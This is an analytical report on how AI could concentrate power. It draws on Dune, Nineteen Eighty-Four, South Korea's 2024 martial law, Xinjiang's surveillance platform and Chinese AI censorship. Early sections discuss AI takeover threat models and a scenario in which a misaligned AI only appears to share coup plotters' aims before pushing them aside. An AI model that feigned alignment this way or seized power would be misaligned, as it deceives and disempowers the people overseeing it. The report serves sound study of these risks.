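# Surveillance AI and the concentration of power, in fiction and in present analysis

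## What it means for power to concentrate through AI

Power concentrates through AI when machines let fewer people make the decisions that everyone else has to live with. Novelists described this danger well before engineers could build such machines. Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) is set in a far future that has outlawed thinking machines. In it, an old woman tells the young hero, Paul Atreides, that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of freedom, but this only "permitted other men with machines to enslave them."

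The revolt that followed, which Herbert called the Butlerian Jihad, happens mostly offstage. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* attributes it more to fear of the people who designed and controlled the AI than to fear of the AI itself. *Dune notes*, an online collection of Herbert's passages on the revolt, partly supports that reading, since none of the passages describes machines trying to exterminate humanity. But the line about "other men" is almost the only one there that mentions human masters. Most of the others are about people who gave up their own judgement, and the revolt's slogan was "Man may not be replaced." The murderous machine came later, in prequels by Kevin J. Anderson and Herbert's son Brian, where an AI called Omnius enslaves humanity.

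The two versions of this fictional war match two separate fears about real AI. Herbert's own version is about people who rule through AI, while the prequels are about what is usually called *AI takeover*, in which an AI system acting on its own goals seizes power, with no human in command.

Preventing an AI takeover can make it easier for people to seize power. Researchers who work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) hope to prevent a takeover by building AI that reliably does what its operators want, but a would-be dictator wants such AI too. The research organisation Forethought argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that human plotters are a danger whether or not alignment succeeds. If it fails without anyone noticing, plotters might seize a state with the help of an AI that only seems to share their aims, and hold it until the AI pushes them aside. But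 people who suspect that an AI might turn on them have a reason not to attempt a power grab with it, as the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours points out in *Extreme power concentration*.

### Power, coups and backsliding

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, adapts this to mean an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Under this definition, formal office gives little power by itself. A general who can stop a president's order has power over the outcome, whatever the constitution provides.

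*Power concentration* means that important decisions require the consent or cooperation of fewer people. It comes in degrees, and power is already unequally distributed. 80,000 Hours counts almost six billion people living in countries without free and fair elections, although no single company earns as much as 1% of the world's income. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for cases where AI lets one actor or a small group disempower most people, and where the resulting order sustains itself so well that nobody can seriously contest or reverse it.

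Power can become concentrated in several ways. In a *coup*, a small group illegitimately seizes control of a state. If the group includes a leader already in office, political scientists call it a *self-coup*. In an *AI-enabled coup*, AI makes the seizure possible by doing work that would otherwise require other people's cooperation. Forethought traces this risk to AI workforces loyal to a single leader, hidden loyalties, and a few people's exclusive access to the best systems. *Backsliding* is slower, with leaders who lawfully won office dismantling the checks on their power one by one. People can also lose influence without any seizure, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. This is called *gradual disempowerment*.

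A *surveillance state* routinely collects and combines data on most of its population in order to control it. A ruler can use surveillance to find out who is resisting, but still needs a way to arrest them. A large part of the difference between older stories about watching machines and newer worries about AI is whether those arrests require people.

80,000 Hours notes that democracies rarely backslide all the way to dictatorship and that mature ones almost never suffer coups. This record offers some comfort, but how much it offers about the future depends on why coups fail, which is in good part because they need so many people.

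### Why rulers need other people

In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) argued that no government has ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers. Slaves always outnumbered their owners, who relied less on superior weapons than on solidarity among themselves. On her account, any government can outgun its rebels, but only as long as soldiers and police obey and are willing to use their guns. Once they stop, the government loses its advantage abruptly. During the Hungarian Revolution of 1956, weapons passed to the rebels within hours in some places. When student protests shook France in 1968, President de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals and won their support with concessions. Arendt inferred from the visit that he could not simply command them.

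Arendt would have rejected Weber's definition. She reserved "power" for what people have when they act together, and called what weapons provide "violence". By her definitions, a tyrant who controlled an arsenal but had no followers would have a great deal of violence and no power. For this report, the disagreement is mostly about words. Weber's usage is more common, and Arendt's observation about numbers can be restated in his terms.

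Forethought breaks a ruler's dependence on other people into parts: force requires soldiers, government requires civil servants, and economic output requires a broad workforce. Soldiers can refuse to fire, which has an immediate effect. Officials can stall, leak or resign. Workers can strike, which takes longer to hurt the ruler but is hard to suppress because the ruler needs their output. Large projects have also needed huge staffs (80,000 Hours gives 130,000 people for the Manhattan Project at its peak), and somebody had to persuade those people that the work was at least acceptable. Stead and Hobbs add the ruling coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, who could challenge the ruler themselves. Dictators have a particular problem with this group because able subordinates are dangerous and safe ones tend to be incompetent.

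A ruler's need for other people's cooperation is not a strong protection, because the number needed may be far less than a majority. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The Khmer Rouge recruited enough people to kill about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Arendt herself thought that Gandhi's non-violent campaign would have ended in massacre if its opponent had been Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. Refusal by the people holding the weapons can matter more than mass refusal by the ruled, which may achieve little.

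### An order refused in Seoul

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. Kwak Jong-keun, who headed the army's special forces, sent troops to the National Assembly on the defence minister's orders. He was then ordered to drag the lawmakers out of the building, but refused because he judged the order "clearly illegal". Kwak gave this account three days later on an opposition lawmaker's YouTube channel, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). He later testified that Yoon had phoned him to demand the removal before the lawmakers had a quorum. JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025) reports Yoon's denial. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that lawmakers broke through a blockade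 of armed soldiers and police and voted to repeal the decree, and martial law was over within hours.

Kwak is an awkward hero, because the account of the refusal is his own and he had good reason to give it. He had also obeyed the earlier order, and in September 2026 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison for his part in the affair (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). In *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, the law scholar Yoomin Won (2025) identifies the Assembly's vote as the most critical moment, which seems right. Enough soldiers and police cooperated to blockade the parliament but not to clear it, and the refusal mattered because it left the lawmakers inside to cast that vote.

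### What changes when AI does the work

Autonomous weapons might not have behaved as Kwak's troops did. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders to which trained humans would be more likely to object. In 1969, Arendt wrote that only robot soldiers could upset the rule that violence depends on support, because they would let "one man with a pushbutton" destroy anyone he pleased. Forecasts about such weapons can be wrong, though. The same essay repeated a prediction that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", but more than half a century later armies still consist largely of people.

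The argument extends beyond armies. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, describes the need for cooperation as a "natural check" on illegitimate power, because soldiers must follow orders, officials must implement policies and citizens must comply. AI could remove this check by doing the work in their place. 80,000 Hours reasons that if machines did all the economic and military work, people would have no labour to withhold and no force to exert, so strikes and uprisings would lose their effect. According to Forethought, a successful plotter could even replace fellow plotters with AI systems afterwards.

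A ruler who governed through AI would still depend on the people who build, program and maintain the machines. Roger Berkowitz concedes this in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), but he thinks it is a poor safeguard, because a programmer or an electrician can justify a day's work more easily than a secret agent can justify an arrest or a killing. There are also few suppliers. Stead and Hobbs report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The ruler would therefore depend on far fewer people than an army and a civil service contain, which is already power concentration in the sense defined above.

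AI systems might also refuse to help. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have historically required, and to turn down illegitimate requests even when they come from Anthropic. If such training holds, automation could preserve some of the check that human refusal provided. But whoever controls the training decides whether the system will refuse at all. Armies train their soldiers too, but a general can't change every soldier's values at once, as a developer could by retraining a model.

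Forethought stressed in April 2025 that its scenarios required AI far beyond the systems of that time and, for the most part, the deployment of that AI in governments and armies. AI is improving fast. Amodei writes that in mid-2022 AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of software, and that by June 2026 they were writing most of the software the big AI companies used. Deployment depends on human decisions, and Amodei allows that the automated drone army still sounds like science fiction. Officials and office workers may well become replaceable before soldiers do. It is also not settled that power will concentrate. Competition could spread capable AI widely, and 80,000 Hours expects people who hold power today, including voters in democracies, to fight to keep it if they can tell what is going on.

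### Three questions for every case

An AI system may be under the command of a head of state, a company, a faction within a government or company, or, after an AI takeover, no human at all. The official account of who is in command can be wrong, and the chain of command can be in dispute even when everyone in it is human, as the argument between Kwak and Yoon about a telephone call shows.

The best measure of how far power has concentrated is whose cooperation the person giving orders still needs. Yoon needed a defence minister, several commanders, and soldiers willing to seize elected politicians. An automated force would shorten that list, though it would probably add some engineers.

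A harmful concentration of power is a far smaller disaster if people can reverse it. In South Korea, a parliamentary vote ended Yoon's martial law in one night. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, and he later received a life sentence for rebellion, which Kim reported in July 2026 that he has appealed. AI could make reversal much harder. 80,000 Hours observes that human dictators die, whereas a government of AI systems might go on pursuing a dead ruler's values indefinitely, and that a regime that dominated the whole world would have no foreign rival to fear. This is more speculative than the argument about soldiers, since no such regime has ever existed, but whether people could reverse one deserves an answer even where the evidence is thin.

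What it means for power to concentrate through AI varies widely across George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Stanisław Lem's tale of King Murdas, the film *Captain America: The Winter Soldier*, the television series *Person of Interest*, the story of the defence computer Colossus and Isaac Asimov's stories of the Machines. It also varies widely across the real systems, plans and studies closest to each work.

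## Nineteen Eighty-Four and China's surveillance system

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) takes place in Oceania, a superstate where a single Party rules about 300 million people. Posters everywhere show the face of its leader, Big Brother, but no character in the novel has met him and he may not exist. The real rulers are the Inner Party, less than 2% of the population. Below them the Outer Party, perhaps another 13%, staffs the ministries. The main character, Winston Smith, is an Outer Party member who rewrites old newspapers at the Ministry of Truth so that the Party's predictions always appear to have been right.

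### The telescreen and the people behind it

Every Party member lives with a telescreen, a wall screen that broadcasts propaganda while filming the room. Winston can dim his but can't switch it off, and it picks up any sound louder than a very low whisper. He doesn't know how often the Thought Police, the Party's secret police, tune in to a particular home. They might conceivably watch everybody all the time, so he behaves as though they do and keeps his face blank even when he is alone. This saves the police a lot of effort, because people who can't tell when they are being watched have to be careful all day.

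The watchers in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* are human. During the compulsory morning exercises, a woman on the screen shouts at Winston by name and number to bend lower. Much of the spying needs no equipment. Winston's neighbour Parsons goes to prison because his small daughter listened at the keyhole and reported what he said in his sleep. The kindly shopkeeper who rents Winston a room is an officer of the Thought Police.

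The other 85% of the population, whom the Party calls proles, mostly have no telescreens in their homes. A few police agents move among them, spread rumours and kill anyone who looks capable of becoming dangerous. Otherwise the Party leaves them to beer, football, the lottery, and machine-written songs and novels. Winston thinks only the proles have the numbers to overthrow the Party, but the Party holds them in contempt and assumes that people who have never learned to compare their lives with anything better will not revolt. There is also a practical reason for leaving them alone, which Orwell didn't spell out.

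### How many watchers it would take

A week has 168 hours, so watching one person around the clock takes 4.2 watchers working 40 hours each. Watching all 300 million people in Oceania would take about 1.26 billion watchers, four times the population. If each watcher switched between 50 screens, each screen would get about a minute of attention an hour, and covering everyone would still take 25 million watchers, more than half of the Party's membership. Watching only the Party's own 45 million members in this way would take just under 4 million. These figures are rough, but Orwell's arrangement seems to be about the most a state could manage with human watchers. It could watch the people who ran the government some of the time, rely on fear the rest of the time, and largely ignore everyone else.

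China would face the same problem if it relied on people to watch its cameras. It publishes no full count of them, but *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cites one estimate of 600 million for a single national programme, Skynet. Watching these around the clock, at 50 cameras per person, would take about 50 million full-time staff, most of them looking at empty corridors and at strangers they did not recognise.

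Software that recognises faces and number plates removes most of this work. It can check every image against a database at any hour, and it lets an officer look up where a car went last Tuesday, which human watchers could not reconstruct from memory. People still have to act on the results. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that a system in Hangzhou had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and alerted officers, who arrested him within 17 minutes. This works well when there are few alerts. In Xinjiang, the authorities built a system that produced alerts about everyday behaviour, and then had to find enough officials to follow them up.

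### The platform in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in China's far north-west, is home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From late 2016 the government subjected them to a campaign of mass detention and political indoctrination, which it justified as counter-terrorism. Police ran much of the campaign through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a database system built by a state-owned military contractor. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) shows how officials used the platform. The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used to communicate with it, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app. The copy dates from November 2017, so the details describe the system as it was then.

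The process began with data collection, some of it automatic, through cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters and petrol stations. At certain checkpoints, machines called "data doors" also copied identifying numbers from people's phones without their knowledge. Officials gathered the rest in person, on the street, in the camps and in people's homes. The app prompted them to enter a person's height, blood type, religious and political status, bank account, car colour and relatives, and the platform linked all of it to the person's national identity number. Local governments told officials to collect data from "everyone in every household".

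The platform then applied rules to the data. Most of the rules Human Rights Watch could identify were simple conditional statements: if a car's driver is not its registered owner, investigate the driver. Others picked out people who used an unusual amount of electricity, whose phone had dropped off the network, or who had been abroad "for too long". The app also listed 36 types of people for special attention, including unofficial imams, people returning from abroad, and anyone who seldom used the front door or had given up smartphones. It labelled 51 internet tools suspicious, including WhatsApp. Some rules extended suspicion from one person to another, so someone could be investigated because a relative had opened a new phone account.

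When a rule matched, the platform sent an official an "investigative mission". For high electricity use, the official saw the meter readings, went to ask about them and chose a reason from a menu that included renovation, new appliances, farming and "no explanation". The official then recorded whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, the instructions for people the system recognised were to collect information, hold them for interrogation or arrest them immediately. Some people ended up in prisons or camps, which by credible estimates held up to a million people. The authorities confined others to their homes or their registered district, or barred them from public places.

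Human Rights Watch never logged in to the platform or connected to its servers, so the code shows what officials had to look for, but not how many people each rule sent to a camp. Interviews with people who had left Xinjiang describe a few cases. Inzhu (a pseudonym) said that police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that it came preinstalled on phones sold in the foreign country where he lived, and she sent a receipt to prove it. Shortly afterwards, the authorities took him to a camp.

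All this required enormous human cooperation. The authorities had sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit and monitor families, and one official described colleagues red-eyed with tiredness from keeping up with the work the platform generated. Reluctant officials under many governments have done such jobs badly or quietly cleared everyone. That was risky here because the app scored officials' performance and logged their location when they sent in a report, and the authorities detained officials they judged disloyal as part of the same campaign. Another Chinese system, Zero Trust, searched officials' records for corruption. Ryan and colleagues report that early versions of the platform also misidentified people and wrongly classed some as high risk, yet police had orders to follow it unquestioningly.

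The division of labour probably made obedience easier too. An official who picks "no explanation" from a menu about an electricity bill leaves the arrest to an officer, who did not decide that the person deserved it. Kwak Jong-keun, the South Korean commander, refused an order that he could recognise as illegal when he heard it. Few of the steps in Xinjiang would have looked illegal to the person carrying them out.

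### Big Brother or Josef K.

The American law scholar Daniel Solove thinks Big Brother is the wrong image for this kind of record-keeping. In *Privacy and Power* (2001), he argued that Orwell's novel had taught people to think of lost privacy as being watched, and of the harm as fear and conformity. But in his view, most of the information in databases is dull, and few people would change their behaviour to hide it. The harm comes when an organisation uses the data to make decisions about people who can't see the file, correct it or find out what it is for. As an image, Solove preferred Franz Kafka's *The Trial* (1925), in which a bank official, Josef K., is arrested, never learns the charge, and spends a year trying to reach a court that nobody can explain to him before two men kill him.

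Solove was writing mainly about companies' databases in the United States, but his argument fits a police system in Xinjiang surprisingly well. A man whom Human Rights Watch call Alim left a police detention centre and moved around freely for a week, until an orange alarm went off as he walked into a shopping mall. Police told him that they updated the list every day and that he would be better off staying at home. He received no notice and had no way to appeal. Another former detainee, Nur, found that his detention had caused his relatives' identity cards to set off checkpoint machines. The data that harmed people was often mundane, as Solove would predict. An official phoned the mother of a student called Aylin and asked how long she had had her phone number. When she said eleven years, the official told her that she was lying and that the answer was seven. She panicked and bought a new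 SIM card with her son's identity card, and two days later the authorities detained both of them.

Still, the platform had a clear purpose, unlike Kafka's court. The region's Party secretary, Chen Quanguo, demanded surveillance with "no blind spots", and an official slogan held that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". People reacted much as Winston does. Many told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours, partly because they didn't know which words or apps counted as unlawful. Orwell anticipated this too. Oceania has no laws, so keeping a diary is not illegal, but Winston still expects to die for it.

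Kafka's *The Trial* is the better guide to what happened to people the platform flagged, but it is misleading about who gained power because it suggests that nobody is in charge. The officials in Xinjiang often could not explain a decision, but they worked for people who could have changed the rules and chose not to.

### Language models in police stations and courts

The platform of 2017 could compare numbers and match names, but it depended on officials to record people's lives by choosing from menus. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read free text, summarise a file and draft a recommendation. Ryan and colleagues looked for these models in procurement notices, company documents and official announcements from 2023 to 2025. They found that many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they were using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One in Weiyuan County,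 Gansu province, said its system analysed suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. The prison administration in Fujian province said it was using DeepSeek to combine prisoners' communications, family background and risk reports into forecasts of their behaviour.

Shanghai has used an AI case-handling system since 2019, and its prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023. The software reviews evidence and recommends sentences. If it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and send an approval form to a superior. The same applies to a decision not to prosecute. The system doesn't replace officials, but leniency in these cases now takes extra paperwork and leaves a record, which may be an easier way to get obedience than full automation.

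It is unclear how much this changes outcomes. Chinese courts convicted 99.7% of defendants in 2024, so they already had little independence, and China's Supreme People's Court says that AI will only assist judges. Ryan and colleagues think that AI worsens existing threats to defendants without creating new kinds. They also warn that vendors and local governments have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do, claims which the researchers did not test. The announcements are good evidence of what Chinese officials want, but weaker evidence that a county police station has a working system.

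### Machines that censor, and the people they still need

The evidence on censorship is better, partly because companies have to hire people to do it. Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for policing their own users, and large firms such as Tencent and Baidu sell censorship software to smaller ones. In Baidu's product, AI models screen text, images and video as people upload them, and block or hold back whatever looks risky. Human reviewers handle the borderline cases, and their decisions help train the models. According to Ryan and colleagues, AI now does much of the online censorship in China and can remove banned material within seconds.

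AI still can't do all of the censorship work. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and found employers asking for "political acumen" and a feel for the news. Software misses satire and coded language, and it can't keep up when the Party changes its mind about what is sensitive. More than 3,000 staffing companies were supplying censors in 2025. Ryan and colleagues expect better models to reduce the dependence on human censors. Commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because there is little money in such small markets, so the government is already paying for models that can monitor speech in those languages.

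Developers can build limits into chatbots, so no one has to delete content afterward. Under a Chinese standard issued in 2025, they must exclude any source of training data with more than 5% prohibited content and test each model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Ryan and colleagues showed several models 200 politically sensitive images and compared the answers. Alibaba's Qwen showed signs of censorship in every type of analysis, even when an American company hosted it. Because of technical limits, the researchers could not tell censorship from weak image recognition in DeepSeek.

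Censors can also leave a post online but limit how many people see it. Chinese rules require recommendation algorithms to promote "positive energy", which in practice means praise for Party policies, and platforms push unwelcome posts far down the results. This makes loyal opinions look popular and critical ones look rare. In a CIVICUS interview, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), Ryan called this sort of manipulation "informational gaslighting". It is less like the telescreen than like Winston's job at the Ministry of Truth, where clerks rewrite the record by hand. A ranking algorithm can do something similar for hundreds of millions of readers at once, although a determined reader might still find the original text.

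### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

None of this shows that surveillance keeps a government in power. The best evidence on that question is in *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues. *AI-tocracy* combines two sets of records from across China. The first covers 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, found in a database built from news reports. The second covers contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies, selected from almost 3 million government purchase contracts.

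The economists first tested whether unrest leads security agencies to buy more facial recognition. For each prefecture (roughly a city and its surroundings), they compared unrest in one three-month period with the agencies' purchases in the next, allowing for permanent differences between places and for nationwide trends. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases barely moved before the unrest and jumped just after it, so the police seem to have been responding to it rather than preparing for it. When the economists used only the unrest that weather helped to trigger, because local governments can't influence the weather, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

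Whether the purchases reduce later protest is harder to establish. Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the AI look as though it caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when conditions favoured protest, meaning certain kinds of local weather at times when people were already protesting elsewhere in China. In simplified form, they estimated:

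unrest = a × (AI stock) + b × (favourable conditions) + c × (AI stock × favourable conditions)

The AI stock is all the AI that local security agencies had bought up to the previous quarter. The estimate for b was about 0.92, so favourable conditions brought more unrest. The estimate for c was about −0.23, which means that one standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of those conditions by a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without the AI made no detectable difference, as the calculation about human watchers suggests.

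The study's weak point is that local governments chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought more might have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked for this and found no such effect on protest from AI bought by other parts of local government, such as hospitals and schools, or from a place's history of unrest. These checks make the result fairly convincing, although the basic estimate of c is imprecise and passes only a loose test of statistical significance. The study also measures the response to passing shocks, not the total number of protests that AI prevented. The economists say their results don't show that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

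Facial recognition may also change whose cooperation the government needs. A year after buying it, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. A firm that won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest produced about ten more software products within two years than it otherwise would have, many of them for ordinary commercial customers. If repression funds better AI and better AI makes repression more effective, the government doesn't face the choice between control and technical progress that people have often assumed dictatorships must make.

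### False alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that governments can get from recognising faces to predicting dissent. Any predictive system needs a threshold for classifying someone as a risk. Lowering it catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, and raising it does the reverse. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and think better technology can redistribute the errors but never eliminate them.

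Their main argument rests on how rare active dissidents are. Let p be the share of people who are real threats, s the share of threats that the system catches, and f the share of innocent people whom it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged person is a real threat is then:

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

In one example, a population of a million people includes ten real threats, and a surveillance system classifies both threats and innocent people correctly 99% of the time. The system would catch nine or ten of the threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand flagged people would be a threat. The police could ignore the list, which would waste the money spent on it, or spend their time bothering people who didn't oppose the government before but may start to as a result.

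Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, because the result depends on how often the system flags innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, about one flagged person in eleven would be a real threat, and a police force could work through that list in a week or two. A language model could also read the file of everyone flagged and might clear most of them before an officer gets involved, as long as it doesn't repeat the first system's mistakes.

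A more serious problem is that the argument assumes false alarms hurt the ruler. In Xinjiang they mostly hurt the people detained. If the estimates of up to a million detainees are right, the authorities locked up as many as one in thirteen of the region's Turkic Muslims, and they evidently preferred this to missing anyone. A government can risk a very low threshold when it applies to a minority that the rest of the country has little contact with. Doing the same to everyone is much more dangerous, as China found out during the pandemic.

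From 2020, a phone app gave people in China a green, yellow or red health code that determined whether they could travel or go out. Some people had to quarantine because of errors that nobody would explain. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns, and some also made political demands. In December the government abandoned most restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a failure of automated control. However, three years of lockdowns might have brought people onto the streets without any app, and the economy was also under strain.

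Ryan and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same protests. Police traced some of the participants afterwards, including people who had covered their faces and had never spoken to an officer, and went to their homes to warn them. The two accounts are compatible, because surveillance failed to predict or stop the crowd but then worked very well for finding the people who had been in it. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people the police already have a reason to look for. Facial recognition could reduce protest without predicting anything, just by making protesters likely to be identified, which is consistent with what Beraja and colleagues found.

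### What fear does to the data

Anastasopoulos and Lian have a better argument, which doesn't depend on how rare dissidents are. Frightened people hide what they think. They use coded words, leave their phones at home and praise the government when someone might be listening. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. A model trained on such behaviour learns what obedience looks like, but it can't learn who is secretly angry if the angry people act like everyone else. More computing power doesn't help, because the right answers are missing from the training data.

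Officials make the information less reliable. Those whose careers depend on stability have a reason to under-report trouble, and a reason to invent it when the central government demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software overstate its accuracy. Leaders then receive a precise-looking score based on distorted reports and software less accurate than advertised, and may trust it more than they would have trusted a nervous official. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the Party's economic figures are worthless. Winston changes a forecast for boot production to fit the official output, and suspects that nobody made any boots at all. Yet Orwell gives the same Party nearly perfect knowledge of Winston's thoughts. A real government that frightened people that much would probably have bad information about both its economy and what people thought.

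Fear also benefits the ruler, as the telescreen shows. If people believe that the system sees everything, they will censor themselves, however poorly it works. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them. They think the bluff can collapse once people see the system fail, and they offer Iran as an example. Women there kept defying the dress code in front of cameras that the government had installed to catch them, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in every province. But the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than thirty thousand people. Once its cameras stopped frightening people, it relied more on men who were willing to shoot than on surveillance.

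### Whether AI helps the other side

In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) argue that AI might also strengthen the people whom governments are watching, but they don't play down the repression. They count 91 countries with above-average levels of digital repression in 2025, up from 86 in 2021, and report rises even in countries that used to have little of it, including the United States. They attribute much of this to AI, which lets security forces search messages, bank records and location data faster than people could, and which poorer governments can increasingly afford. Repression grew while AI spread, but the figures don't measure how much of the growth AI caused, because they also cover internet shutdowns and older forms of censorship.

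Feldstein and Joshi argue that the same technologies help citizens to organise and expose corruption. They point to Hungary, where revelations about corruption and new channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful government, and to Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters forced leaders from office. These were real defeats for governments, but they are weak evidence about AI because people relied mainly on smartphones, social media and independent reporting. An activist can use a language model to translate a leaked document or search thousands of pages of public contracts, which could matter a lot. But the police can use one for the same tasks, and they also have the cameras, the bank records and the power to arrest. Anastasopoulos and Lian, who are otherwise optimistic about resistance, concede that governments have far more resources than their opponents.

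Exposure also has more effect where people can act on what they learn. Hungarians could vote their government out once they had learned enough about it. The blank-paper protesters in China got a hated policy withdrawn, but the surveillance system and the Party that commands it stayed in place.

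## Rulers who want to replace their officials with AI

In Oceania the telescreens hang mostly in the homes of Party members, who run the state and are therefore best placed to betray it. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem satirized this fear of insiders in a 1964 fable about a robot king called Murdas, who is so afraid of his ministers, his court and his family that he kills them all. Still afraid, he extends himself mechanically into every corner of his capital, until he and the kingdom are one machine and nobody is left to betray him. But when he falls asleep, his dreams start to conspire against him.

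According to Culture.pl, the critic Stanisław Barańczak compared Lem's robot fables to mock-heroic poems, which parody poems about gods and heroes. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) takes Murdas more seriously, as a ruler whose plan real dictators are now trying to carry out. Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier make this argument at greater length in the Foreign Affairs article *The AI Autocrat*.

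### Why dictators promote mediocre people

Dictators need censors, police officers, intelligence analysts and clerks, but can't fully trust any of them. Subordinates shirk, steal, lie, leak and sometimes plot. Talented ones are more dangerous, because a general who can win a war can probably also organise a coup. Political scientists call this the *loyalty-competence trade-off*. Dictators have usually chosen loyalty and hired what Arendt called "crackpots and fools", so their states govern badly and cope poorly with crises.

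Some invented numbers show why this can be a sensible choice. Let q be the chance that a general wins the ruler's next war, and b the chance that the general turns on the ruler. If the two are independent, the ruler survives with probability:

q × (1 − b)

An able general with q = 0.9 and b = 0.3 gives the ruler a 63% chance of survival. A mediocre one with q = 0.7 and b = 0.05 gives 66.5%, so the ruler promotes the mediocre general and accepts a weaker army.

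AI could change this calculation in two ways, which Gunitsky calls monitoring and substitution. If AI helped the ruler watch the able general closely enough to cut b to 0.1, the chance of survival would rise to 81%, and talent would be worth the risk. If a machine could do the general's job equally well and never turn on anyone, the chance of survival would rise to 90%, provided that nobody who builds or runs the machine could betray the ruler either.

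### Watching officials

Rulers have traditionally watched their officials through informers, who have their own interests. Software can detect, without relying on gossip, that a local official has started spending more or meeting different people. The police platform in Xinjiang also tracked the officials who used it, while Zero Trust, China's anti-corruption system, mainly targeted officials.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal control bodies developed Zero Trust, an AI system for detecting corruption among officials. Chen reports in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* that the system compared records from more than 150 protected government databases to map officials' relationships and evaluate their work and private lives. It ran in only 30 counties and cities but helped to catch 8,721 officials, or about 290 in each on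 average. According to Gunitsky, their offences were embezzlement and nepotism.

Local governments began rolling back the system in 2019. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well and that the officials it monitored pressed for its removal. Chen also reports resistance from officials, but as only one of many difficulties. If Gunitsky is right, the case shows how hard it is for a ruler to monitor officials without their help, since the officials being watched worked for the same local governments that had to accept the system.

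Chinese officials still risked punishment after the rollback. In 2025 the authorities penalised 983,000 people for corruption (Nation Thailand, *China punishes 69 senior officials in 2025 graft crackdown*, 2026). Everyone Zero Trust caught would amount to less than 1% of that number. China's leaders have also kept trying to use AI to catch corrupt officials. In January 2026 the Party's top anti-corruption body called for more digital supervision, but stressed that the use of technology should be regulated and based on law (Yang, *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*, 2026).

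Some of the newer systems target only public contracts, which officials may accept more readily than AI that investigates their families. Guidelines from eight government agencies, which StratNews Global describes in *Xi Pushes AI to Root Out Bidding Corruption*, provide for AI that flags suspicious documents and supervises bid-review committees. Alerts from one such system in Zhejiang province led investigators to confirmed cases of bribery and bid-rigging, according to the OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026).

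Surveillance tools that can catch corrupt officials can also find honest ones who obstruct a ruler. Nagawa (2026) points out in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians can't see everything they think and do. As governments merge records once kept in separate systems, leaders can identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. This applies to democracies as well and wouldn't require a coup.

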